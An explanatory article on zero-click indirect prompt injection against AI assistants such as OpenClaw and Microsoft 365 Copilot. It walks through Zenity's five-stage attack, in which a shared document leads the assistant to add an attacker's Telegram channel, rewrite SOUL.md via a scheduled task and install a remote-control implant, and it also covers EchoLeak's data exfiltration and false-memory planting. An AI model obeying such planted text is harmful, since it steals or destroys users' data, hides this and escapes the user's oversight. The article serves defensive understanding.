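# Zero-click attacks on AI assistants with system access: from a document to remote control of a computer

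## What an AI assistant with system access is, and what a zero-click attack is

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. The tools might search the web, open an email or save a file. Some assistants also have system access, which is permission to read and write files and run commands on the computer they run on. A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the device or assistant, so the victim doesn't have to click a suspicious link or ignore a warning. Security researchers have shown that such attacks can work on assistants with system access. An attacker publishes a web page or sends a document, the victim's assistant reads it during ordinary work, and the assistant then runs the attacker's commands on the victim's computer.

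A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that, unlike a bare model, keeps state from one turn to the next, carries out plans in several steps, and uses tools to change things outside itself. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, settings and permissions. When an agent opens a file or sends a message, the model only writes a text request for the action, and the harness carries it out.

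### The agent loop

Suppose a user texts an assistant to ask what a client changed in a draft contract and to have it add the new deadline to the calendar. The harness receives the message and assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this pass. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, the context starts with a system prompt (standing instructions). The harness builds this prompt from a base text, descriptions of installed add-ons and some files it loads at startup, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. The context also includes the conversation so far and the new message. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to the user's history, or even to its own capabilities, unless the harness has put them in the context.

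The model reads all this and produces either a reply or a tool request, a short structured text with the name of a tool and the settings to use. The harness intercepts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model then reads again. In the contract example, the first pass might produce a mail search, the second a request to open the attachment, and the third, with the text of the contract in the context, a request to create a calendar entry. On the fourth pass the model writes its reply and the loop stops.

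The user may see only the first message and the last. The work in between can take a while. By default, OpenClaw allows up to 48 hours for each attempt by a model. Text that a tool fetched early stays in the context for later passes, at least until the harness shortens the conversation to save space.

### Instructions and data in one stream

By the third pass, the client's contract sits in the same sequence of text as the system prompt and the user's request, and that sequence is the model's only input. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer, 2026) describes how developers use special markers to split the input into sections for the system prompt, the user, the model's own earlier output and the tool results. They also train the model not to follow instructions in a tool result. But the markers are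 part of the same sequence, and respecting them is a tendency the model learns in training, which the input format does not enforce.

Databases once had a similar problem. On a carelessly written website, text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a database command. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Mainstream language models have no equivalent separate input for data.

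Having the model ignore every instruction it finds in a document wouldn't help either, because users often want the assistant to act on what a document contains. A user may want the deadline in a contract added to the calendar, and a to-do list or a set of installation notes consists almost entirely of instructions. The assistant has to act on some of what it reads and disregard the rest, and it has only the model's reading of the text to tell which is which.

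Prompt injection attacks use text to override the instructions a model already has. In the early cases the attacker was the user, typing into a chatbot to get around its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the version relevant here, in which someone with no authority over the assistant hides instructions in content that it reads. The researchers' targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Invisible text on the page was enough to change what the chatbot did. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools and some test applications of their own.

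Greshake and colleagues argued that letting a model process text from strangers is analogous to executing code from strangers. In early 2023 this was still mostly an analogy, because a hijacked Bing Chat could mislead its user or coax personal details out of them but couldn't install anything on their computer. Greshake and colleagues expected more harmful attacks on assistants that read email, call other services and keep a memory between sessions.

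With system access, the analogy is almost literal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Codex system card* (September 2025), a safety document for a coding agent that can work on the user's own machine, lists leaking the user's code, planting a backdoor in it, and deleting all the files on a computer among the possible results of a successful injection. The loop makes this worse. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) stress that a changed objective is more dangerous than a wrong answer because, once the model has accepted it, it keeps shaping later planning and tool use.

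### OpenClaw

Much of the research on these attacks uses OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI assistant that people install on their own Windows, macOS or Linux machine, or on a rented cloud server. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. People talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or another messaging app. Users choose the language model, and OpenClaw can send its context to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others.

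OpenClaw can use the file system, the command line and a web browser, and users also connect it to their accounts. For live tests in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected a copy on a Mac Mini to a real Gmail account and to the payment service Stripe, and controlled it over Telegram. OpenClaw also keeps files about itself and its owner, which it reloads at each session and can rewrite. When McCauley and colleagues examined it in February 2026, it ran commands without asking the user. By default, it ran them outside any sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Users could turn a sandbox on, but they had to know to do so.

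It is harder to say how many people use OpenClaw. On the code-hosting site GitHub, where users "star" projects they like, it had over 100,000 stars at the start of February 2026 and more than 330,000 by the time of the survey by Wang and colleagues in May, but a star is more like a bookmark than a sign of use. The live-test paper by Wang and colleagues repeats a press figure of over 220,000 running copies. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) reported in March that one line of Tencent's cloud servers alone had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users, and that nearly 1,000 people had come to an event in Shenzhen to get it installed. These figures date from February to May 2026, and large companies now offer rival assistants, so the current number of users could be much higher or lower.

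### Whose computer the assistant can reach

Two of those rivals came out in September 2026, Meta's Muse on the 8th and OpenAI's Dots three weeks later. Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Unlike OpenClaw, Muse runs in Meta's cloud, where each person's Muse has its own virtual machine, a software emulation of a computer. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it has a browser there and can use the apps the person connects, such as email. A Dot also has its own cloud computer and can connect to email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or Apple's iCloud.

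If an injection succeeds and the permissions allow it, an assistant of this kind could send mail in the user's name, pass on private documents or spend money, all without access to the user's laptop. But an attacker's program would run on a cloud machine that holds one assistant and its data. On a laptop, the same program might find saved passwords, years of files and a connection to an employer's network. The risk therefore depends on whose computer the commands run on, perhaps more than on whether the assistant can run commands at all.

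By December 2026 neither product fits clearly into one category. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reported that users can give a Dot access to their local computer to retrieve files or browse the internet. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes analysing files on the user's computer among the tasks a Dot can start in Codex or ChatGPT Work, two of the company's other agent products. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots*, Meta has added control of Mac apps to Muse since launch.

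An assistant that can retrieve files can do much less than one that can run any command, and what an assistant can do by controlling apps depends on the apps. It appears that both products start as cloud assistants working through online accounts, and that users can give them some access to their own machines. The same product can therefore put one customer's laptop at risk but not another's. The number of customers is also growing, as OpenAI now offers Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and has turned them on by default for its Enterprise customers.

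### Zero-click attacks before AI assistants

The term "zero-click" comes from an older kind of attack, mostly on phones. The best-documented case is FORCEDENTRY, an exploit (an attack that uses a software flaw) for Apple's iMessage. Bill Marczak and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it in a backup of a Saudi activist's iPhone and reported it in September 2021. They attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, later reconstructed how it worked.

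The attacker sent a message with an attachment whose name ended in ".gif", the extension for short animations. iMessage prepares such animations for display as soon as they arrive, before the recipient sees anything. The software that did this identified a file's format from its contents, regardless of its name. The contents were a PDF, so the phone passed the file to its PDF parser, the code that reads that format. The PDF contained an image in an old compression format for scanned pages. The decoder for that format had an arithmetic error. When it added up the sizes of the image's parts, the total could overflow the variable that held it. The decoder then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it.

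That mistake let the attackers alter the phone's memory. They made more than 70,000 logic gates from the image format's operations for combining pixels, and used them to build a small working computer inside the decoder. This computer ran the next stage of the attack, which ended with Pegasus on the phone. The owner didn't have to do anything, as long as the phone could receive messages.

The usual security terms apply equally well to this case and the AI ones. Network defenders call a user's device, such as a phone, laptop or workstation, an endpoint, and here the endpoint was the phone. The exploit achieved remote code execution, which means that an attacker elsewhere runs commands of their choice on the victim's computer. A backdoor is a hidden way for the attacker to return after the first intrusion. Command and control is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to a compromised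 machine and receives the results.

FORCEDENTRY depended on a bug that let Apple's decoder write outside its own memory, and Apple released a fix within a week of receiving the files from Citizen Lab. Indirect prompt injection needs no such bug. The harness fetches a document, the model reads it and writes a valid tool request, and the harness runs the tool, all as the designers intended, so there is no coding error to correct. Greshake and colleagues noted that prompt injection also requires less expertise than other attacks on machine-learning systems. And because an assistant with system access can already run commands, the attacker only has to influence which ones it runs.

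Assistants also have ordinary bugs, which are distinct from injection. McCauley and colleagues describe a flaw that let an attacker run commands through OpenClaw if its user merely visited a malicious web page. The developers fixed it quickly, but roughly a third of the internet-facing OpenClaw servers the researchers found were still running versions from before the fix.

The older attack, a memory exploit, is more reliable than an injection. It works in much the same way on every device with the vulnerable version of the software. An injection depends on how a language model responds to it, and the same text may succeed with one model and fail with another, or fail on a second try with the same one.

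## One attack from start to finish: a shared document takes over a workstation

In February 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, showed how a single document could give an attacker lasting control of an employee's computer. Its paper *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes the whole attack, from the document to a remote-control program on the machine.

An office employee installs OpenClaw on a Windows workstation as a personal assistant and sets it to use a model such as GPT-5.2. They connect it to the company's Slack, so they can send it tasks and get the results by chat. They also connect it to Google Workspace, which holds the company's email, calendars and documents. Both are ordinary steps. OpenClaw's developers document the Slack connection, and the installer offers the Google one early in setup.

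From then on, the assistant regularly reads text from outsiders, because anyone can send the employee an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file. The researchers used a document, but they note that a web page or a message in a group chat could also have worked.

### Stage 1: The assistant reads the document

The document began with normal business text. Further down, the researchers had hidden an instruction in a form that OpenClaw would process as part of its task. When the employee gave the assistant a job that involved the document, the instruction entered the model's context with the rest of the text.

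This stage used only one permission, access to the employee's documents, which the employee had granted for this kind of work. The employee had little chance of noticing anything, because the attack didn't require them to open the document, and if they had opened it, the top would have looked harmless.

The assistant had no barrier between the text it read and the instructions it followed. In their tests, the researchers saw no safeguard in OpenClaw against indirect prompt injection and concluded that it relied mainly on the model's own training. But according to a draft threat model (a list of ways to attack a system) that OpenClaw (2026) last updated on 4 February, the harness put tags and a security notice around outside content. Both accounts could be true if these labels didn't cover this route, or if the researchers didn't count them as a safeguard. Labels can't block anything, and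 OpenClaw's developers rated the remaining risk as high because the model might ignore them.

A stronger check was available, but users had to set it up themselves. *Security*, the project's guide from late January, when the project was called Moltbot, recommended having a separate agent without tools read untrusted content and pass a summary to the main assistant. That agent might have repeated the hidden instruction in its summary, but it couldn't have changed any settings.

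### Stage 2: The assistant adds a chat connection

The hidden instruction led OpenClaw to connect itself to the messaging service Telegram, using a bot token and the name of an approved sender that the instruction supplied.

A Telegram bot is an account that any program can operate if it has the bot's token, a secret string. The researchers had created a bot in advance. Once OpenClaw had the token, it operated that bot, and whatever the researchers typed to the bot reached the assistant on the employee's computer.

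The approved sender was the attacker's Telegram account. By default, according to Moltbot, OpenClaw sent unknown people a pairing code and ignored their messages until the owner approved them. People on its allowlist didn't need a code, and the assistant could add entries to that list, so it could let the attacker in without asking the employee.

This stage relied on OpenClaw's permission to change its own settings, which is convenient for users who want to adjust something by chat. The employee got no alert, and the message confirming that the new connection worked went to the attacker. The configuration now contained a Telegram entry, but few people have a reason to look there. The company's administrators couldn't see much either, because the attacker's orders now traveled outside the Slack and Google systems they manage.

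A confirmation request that only the employee could answer would probably have stopped the attack here. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, a news report on the demonstration, recommends explicit approval for any new connection. But OpenClaw's threat model lists only file permissions as protection against tampering with the configuration. The developers rated the remaining risk as medium, on the grounds that an attacker would need local access to the computer. The demonstration undercuts this reasoning, because a remote attacker worked through the assistant, which had local access. The developers also recommended integrity checks and a log of configuration changes, but in September OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* still listed both only as recommendations.

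MITRE, a US non-profit that classifies attack techniques for defenders, lists this kind of step as *Modify AI Agent Configuration* in its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, such a change can outlast the agent that made it and affect every other agent with the same configuration.

### Stage 3: The attacker gives orders

The attacker no longer had to hide orders and could send them to OpenClaw as plain chat messages from an approved sender. For example, the researchers could ask for a list of the files on the employee's desktop. In their first demonstration of this access, they told the assistant to find certain files, send the contents to a server they controlled and permanently delete the originals.

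OpenClaw did this with the same rights the employee used every day to read and write files and run commands. By default it didn't ask for approval, and a review dated 9 February found that this was true even for destructive operations and sending data elsewhere (MITRE, 2026).

The employee might have noticed that files were missing, but only afterwards. The attack probably also left a written trace, because OpenClaw saved transcripts of its sessions on the computer. By default, it put direct messages from all chat services into one session, so the attacker's orders may have ended up in the same transcript as the employee's requests. But transcripts are ordinary files, so an attacker who can delete files could delete them too.

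Several checks could have limited the damage. A sandbox without access to the employee's folders would have protected the files. Limiting connections to a list of permitted internet addresses would have stopped the copying but not the deletion. According to OpenClaw's threat model, its web-fetching tool blocked requests to internal network addresses but allowed external ones. Approval prompts could also have helped, but only if they went to the employee and not to the attacker's Telegram chat.

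### Stage 4: A scheduled task keeps control in place

An employee who discovered the Telegram connection could remove it, so the researchers used it to set up a second way in.

The researchers started with SOUL.md, a file that describes the assistant's identity, tone and limits. OpenClaw loads this file into the model's context at every interaction, so a change to it affects everything the assistant does later. They told OpenClaw to create a scheduled task, a job that Windows runs automatically at set times. Every two minutes, the task rewrote SOUL.md to include an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's server.

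Removing the Telegram connection would now achieve little, because the assistant would still fetch commands from the server when it next ran. Correcting SOUL.md wouldn't help for long, since the task would put the instruction back within two minutes. Restarting the computer wouldn't help either. Someone would have to find and delete the task as well as repair the file. MITRE's *AI Agent* classifies this use of a victim's assistant as a form of command and control, which attackers traditionally ran through a separate malicious program.

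Both permissions were legitimate. OpenClaw could run commands, including the one that creates a scheduled task, and it was supposed to be able to edit its identity file. Under OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the assistant may update the file as it learns who it is and should tell the user about any change. That rule would have offered little protection here, because Windows made the repeated changes and the model didn't have to be involved.

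The employee could have found the new text in SOUL.md, or the new task in Windows' list of scheduled tasks. To prevent the change, SOUL.md would have had to be stored where neither the assistant nor its scheduled task could write to it. Underhill suggests making such files unchangeable while the assistant runs. If the task ran under the employee's account, as seems likely, the protection would have to hold against that account too. A sandbox would have been simpler, since it could have stopped the assistant from creating a task on the computer.

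In a later version of the security guide, from May 2026, OpenClaw's developers advised treating anyone who can modify the assistant's files or settings on the computer as a trusted operator. The attacker could now modify these files, and so counted as a trusted operator by that standard.

### Stage 5: The assistant installs a remote-control program

Up to this point, the researchers depended on the language model, which could misunderstand or refuse their orders. To bypass it, they told OpenClaw to download and run a program from Sliver, an open-source command-and-control toolkit that security testers use to imitate attackers. The program connected to the researchers' server and gave them direct control of the computer. They then browsed its files and copied out sensitive data.

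OpenClaw needed only its permission to download and run files. The employee might have noticed an unfamiliar process or an antivirus warning, but Zenity Labs didn't report what security software the workstation had, if any. The omission matters because companies have long used software to detect remote-control programs, and some allow only approved programs to run. Either measure might have stopped this stage, even if the assistant itself had no protection.

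If the program did run, however, uninstalling OpenClaw would no longer remove the attacker. The researchers mention password theft, movement to other computers on the network and ransomware as possible next steps, but they didn't demonstrate any of these.

### Why the attack needed no software vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers designed it to read documents, change its settings, run commands, edit SOUL.md and download files. Zenity Labs only had to get it to do these things for an attacker instead of its user, so the attack didn't need a software vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone do what a program is supposed to prevent). Zenity's Chris Hughes told Underhill that the attack used "native features and capabilities of OpenClaw".

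MITRE reached a similar conclusion from four other OpenClaw cases. Its analysts argued that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy rather than rely on low-level bugs alone. They also criticized the design for letting one agent both read untrusted content and take highly privileged actions.

OpenClaw's developers agree at least about the classification. Their May guide doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attacker also bypasses a policy, a login check or a sandbox. They describe running commands without approval as a deliberate choice for a computer with one trusted user. A company may therefore have no patch to install, and a vulnerability scanner may have nothing to find.

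What counts as a vulnerability can change, though. By April 2026, OpenClaw had a guard to stop the assistant from changing certain settings. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), a security advisory, reports that the guard didn't cover several important settings, including those for the sandbox. A model manipulated by a prompt injection could have changed them permanently. The developers treated this gap as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2026.4.20. Zenity Labs were right that their attack needed no vulnerability, but this was partly because OpenClaw placed so few restrictions on the assistant.

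### How much one demonstration can establish

The demonstration comes from one company, Zenity, which sells products that monitor and restrict AI agents and so has a commercial interest in making the danger look serious. Research from HiddenLayer, another security company, provides some support. In one of the four cases in MITRE's review, McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer got OpenClaw to keep following commands from a remote server after it read a malicious web page. They used a different way in and got much the same result.

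Zenity Labs withheld the text of the injection, which was a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly. The researchers also gave no success rate, so the attack might have worked on the first attempt or the fiftieth. The uncertainty is mostly about the first two stages, in which the model had to follow an instruction from a document. After that, the orders came from an approved sender, so the model had less reason to refuse them, though it could still have refused to install a remote-control program.

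The researchers also wrote that replacing the model wouldn't materially change the outcome, but they published no comparison of models to support this. According to the project's January guide, resistance to prompt injection varies from one model to another, and smaller and cheaper models are generally easier to manipulate. The attack could plausibly work on several models, but it is much less likely to work equally often on all of them.

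The results also reflect OpenClaw's default settings in early 2026. The developers have since restricted which settings the assistant can change, although the sandbox was still optional in OpenClaw's September documentation. Underhill reported on 4 February that there was no indication that anyone had used the technique outside the laboratory, but the research had only just come out.

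## How outside content reaches the assistant without a click

Zenity Labs used a document, but attackers have several other ways to put text in front of an assistant.

| Route | Who can write to it | What makes the assistant read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A scheduled inbox check, a request to go through recent mail, or a search that matches the message |
| Calendar invitation | Usually anyone who knows the address | A scheduled check, or a question about the user's plans |
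| Shared document | Anyone who can send the user a file or share one | A task that involves the document, or a search across the user's files |
| Contact card or location | Anyone who can message the user | The user passes it on to the assistant |
| Chat message | Other members of a group or workspace, and on some apps strangers | A scheduled check of the channel, or a request for a summary |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | A web search, a link, or a scheduled check of a feed |
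| Notification | Any app or sender whose text appears in it | It appears on a screen that the assistant is reading |

Email is probably the easiest route. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the address can deliver a message without permission, and that users expect the assistant to read and act on their mail. A few months earlier, the same group's *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compared several routes. It rated email and calendar invitations as equally easy for an attacker to use, but judged that assistants read email much more often. These are the researchers' own worst-case ratings, not measurements. Still, an attack on Anthropic's Claude Desktop Extensions began with a calendar entry.

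OpenClaw's pairing code stops strangers from giving the assistant orders directly over chat, but it doesn't cover messages the assistant reads in its owner's account. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of a user who asks OpenClaw to turn their Telegram messages into a to-do list. The assistant can then read everything in the account, and it treats a link from an unknown sender like a message from family.

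An attacker who uses a web page can't choose who reads it, but doesn't need anyone's address either.

There seems to be little research specifically on notifications. The closest work is on agents that operate phones. *Not an A11y* (2026) describes how such an agent reads the screen at every step, before it taps, scrolls or types. A notification puts a few of the sender's words on that screen, so the agent would probably read them even if they were unrelated to its task. But notifications are short and often disappear quickly, which limits what an attacker can do with them.

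### How much the user has to do

People use "zero-click" for attacks that differ quite a lot in what the victim has to do. The assistant's reading of outside content is automatic if it happens on a schedule or when something arrives, even if the user is away from the computer. It is incidental if the assistant reads the attacker's text while doing an ordinary task for the user, such as summarizing recent mail. It is deliberate if the user has to open, upload, forward or approve a particular item.

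The iMessage attack FORCEDENTRY was automatic, requiring no action from the victim. Most published attacks on AI assistants are incidental, meaning that the user must give the assistant a task that involves the hostile content. These include several that their discoverers or the press called zero-click. In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the employee had to give OpenClaw a task that involved the document. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that tests OpenClaw, places a hostile email in the inbox and has the user ask the assistant to check the last five emails and reply.

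Another example is ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that researches users' questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with hidden text led the tool to collect sensitive data from a connected Gmail inbox and send it out by visiting a web address. The service itself made the request, so the user's browser and the company's endpoint monitoring might have had no trace of it. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

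The security company Radware used both "one-click" and "zero-click" to describe ZombieAgent, a set of attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI fixed on 16 December 2025. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, the "one-click" version needs the victim to upload a file, which is deliberate. The "zero-click" version uses an email and starts when the victim asks ChatGPT to read it. ChatGPT then sends the data out before the victim sees the content. Reading the email is incidental if the victim asks for a summary of the whole inbox, but closer to deliberate if they have to point ChatGPT to that one message.

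Incidental attacks still count as "zero-click", but the attacker has to wait for the user to make a suitable request, and the user is then at the screen and might notice something odd in the reply.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-known attack labeled zero-click is EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, chats and the company's internal sites for relevant text and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot's searches included mail from outside the company.

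Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, worked out an attack on this design in January 2025. Ravia (2025), who heads the group, describes a single email in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The email contained no malware and was written as if for a human colleague, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed it.

Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. The email covered several common office topics, such as leave and the onboarding of new staff, so Copilot could bring it into the context while answering a range of harmless questions. Ravia writes that the attack didn't rely on specific user behavior, which is fair in that many questions would work, but an employee who never used Copilot would have been safe. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, assumes a victim who uses Copilot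 at least occasionally.

Once the email was in the context, Copilot followed the email's instructions. It wrote the most sensitive information in the context into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data out. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but a Teams service on that list could fetch content from elsewhere, and it passed the request to the attacker's server. Copilot's reply didn't mention the email, and the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

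The attacker could get anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat so far and the files and messages Copilot had retrieved for the question.

Aim Labs removed the need for a click in stages. In the first version of its attack, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's reply. A later version used an image instead, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. The final version worked without the employee clicking a link or accepting an invitation.

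The first version resembled an older attack on Copilot from February 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

This history explains a disagreement about how new EchoLeak was. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Ravia's, considered it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, and didn't think it needed a new name. Willison is right that the mechanism wasn't new, but EchoLeak was new in letting a stranger steal data from a major office product without the employee clicking on anything.

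Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made initial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said it had affected no customers, and on 14 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

### Why EchoLeak stopped at data theft

Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, but it had no tool for running commands on their computer. As Reddy and Gujral note, it couldn't send an email on its own either. The injected instructions could therefore influence only what Copilot looked up and what it wrote in its reply. The data got out because the browser loaded an image.

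The official description of EchoLeak as "AI command injection" is a little misleading here, because the commands were instructions to the model. The flaw is listed in the entry's title as an information disclosure vulnerability. On OpenClaw, an equally successful email could also have run a program.

### What a severity score counts as user interaction

Security teams often decide what to fix first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. One CVSS field records whether the victim has to take part in the attack. In version 3.1, its only values are "none" and "required". *User Interaction*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, defines the older "required" value to mean that a user must take some action before an attack can work.

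The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two CVSS 3.1 severity scores for EchoLeak. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both entered "none" for user interaction, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question first. The scores differ because of other fields, mainly whether the attack had effects beyond the vulnerable component.

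Rating EchoLeak's user interaction as "none" rather than "required" raised its severity scores. The CVSS formula multiplies several factors for how easy an attack is, and the factor for user interaction is 0.85 for "none" and 0.62 for "required". With "required", Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 (high instead of critical) and the other score would have been 6.5 (medium instead of high).

Version 4 of CVSS handles such cases better because it splits "required" into "passive" and "active". The security company Tenable gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction and switching off a security feature as an example of active. CERT/CC defines passive interaction as limited and involuntary, which fits incidental reading quite well. Most deliberate reading would count as active. But a security team can't tell from a "none" in an older score whether an assistant reads hostile text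 by itself or only after the user asks it something.

### Contact cards and locations in OpenClaw

In 2026, researchers at the security company Imperva used a contact card to get OpenClaw to run their own program. This went further than EchoLeak, but it also needed more from the victim.

Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes tests with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers first hid an instruction in an image, telling the assistant to download and run a script from their server. The model didn't follow it. They then put a similar instruction in the name field of a contact. The messaging app showed only the start of the name, so the victim would have seen nothing unusual. When the victim shared the contact with OpenClaw, for instance to have it look up the person's business, the assistant ran the script, which only created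 an empty file to prove that it had run. The attack also worked with a vCard, a standard contact file that WhatsApp supports, and with the label of a shared location.

In all three cases, the victim had to deliberately pass the item to the assistant. That isn't much protection, because people share contacts and locations all the time and the victim couldn't see the instruction.

Imperva offers two explanations for the result. One is that OpenClaw put warning labels around text from the web but inserted contact names and location labels directly into the user's message, so the model couldn't tell that a stranger had written part of it. The other is that models have seen many attacks with images in training but few with contact cards, an explanation that The Hacker News (2026) repeated in June. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because the contact card differed from the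 image in both respects. The researchers also report results for only one model and give no success rate.

OpenClaw's developers responded in version 2026.4.23, which moves contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate channel for untrusted data. The model might still follow an instruction in that data, as it might with the web text that OpenClaw labels. Imperva saw similar weaknesses in other, unnamed assistants. It also warned about a single contact or location that thousands of people share, though each victim would still have to give it to an assistant with enough access to run the script.

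### Assistants that read without a request

Automatic reading becomes more common as developers build proactive assistants, which decide when to help. In OpenClaw, for example, a timer called the heartbeat activates the assistant at regular intervals to go through a list of standing tasks, such as checking for urgent email.

In their heartbeat paper, Zhang and colleagues examined the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. By default, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation. If the assistant found nothing worth reporting, the user saw nothing. But the text it had read could stay in the context, so a stranger's message might still be there when the model handled the user's next request. A proposal from February would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session's transcript, though the researchers note that the session would still be shared.

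Researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had OpenClaw agents browse it during heartbeats. They planted posts with false claims, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw, instead of hidden instructions. Some agents read only the planted post, and the user later asked them to save the day's useful findings to memory. In a new session without web search, the false claim misled the agent in 76% of runs. The figure fell to 18% when the planted post was one of 20, and it was zero in both cases when the user didn't ask the agent to save anything.

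Regular browsing gives an attacker more opportunities, but each one may be less effective in a busy feed. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. An explicit instruction might work better or worse than a false claim.

The group's later paper compares automatic and incidental reading. Zhang and colleagues ran 56 test cases, each with one hostile email, written to plant a false memory, among harmless ones. In one condition the user asked the assistant to check the inbox, and in the other a scheduled task triggered the check. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant stored the memory, the user saw no sign of this, and the memory changed a later answer.

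The attacks succeeded more often with the scheduled check on all six models. With GPT-5.4, they succeeded in 49 cases, against 42 when the user had asked. This model stored the false memory about equally often either way, in 54 and 53 cases, so most of the difference came from what the user could see. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, stored the memory in 41 cases during scheduled checks but in only 29 when the user had asked, which suggests that the model itself was easier to influence in the background. A user's presence can help very little, since attacks on GPT-5.4 still succeeded in three quarters of the 56 cases where the user had asked.

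Proactive assistants may also weaken the protection of requiring user approval. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that make recommendations and offer follow-up help on their own initiative. The attacker was a provider who could write only the text accompanying its own product, and used that text to tell the assistant to promote the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the product more often in all 18 combinations of three test environments and six user models. The average increase ranged from 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the environment.

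The provider never saw the users' private information, but the assistant had legitimate access to it and used it to explain why the product suited each person. If a hijacked assistant can argue for an attacker's request this way, the user's approval is a weaker check than it seems. But the users in this study were language models, and the products always met their basic requirements, so real people might be much harder to persuade to install something harmful.

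## How text that is read turns into commands that are run

Text from a stranger can affect a computer only by leading the harness to run a tool. An injection causes harm only if the model follows the planted instruction, the assistant has a tool that can do the harm, and nothing outside the model blocks the tool call.

Some of the attacks above fell short because one of the three conditions was missing. Gemini didn't follow the instruction that Imperva hid in an image, so OpenClaw never ran the script, although it could have. Copilot followed the instructions in the EchoLeak email, but it had no tool for running commands, so the attacker could get data but not control of the computer. In Zenity Labs' demonstration, all three held at every stage.

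Different people control these conditions. The company that trains the model has the most influence over what it accepts. The harness's developers and the user decide which tools it has. Either of them, or an employer's IT department, can add blocks. This division of control explains much of the disagreement over who should prevent such attacks.

### Why a model accepts an instruction from a stranger

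People rarely spell out everything they want. A user might ask an assistant to arrange conference travel without giving the dates, hotel or booking site, and expect it to find them in their email and calendar. The model has to infer what the task requires from everything in its context.

An attacker posing as the organizers might send one of those emails, saying that attendees must install a registration program before they book. The model can mistake this for another step in its task. It is probably more likely to follow this instruction than a blunt order to ignore the user, because installing the program doesn't conflict with anything the user asked for.

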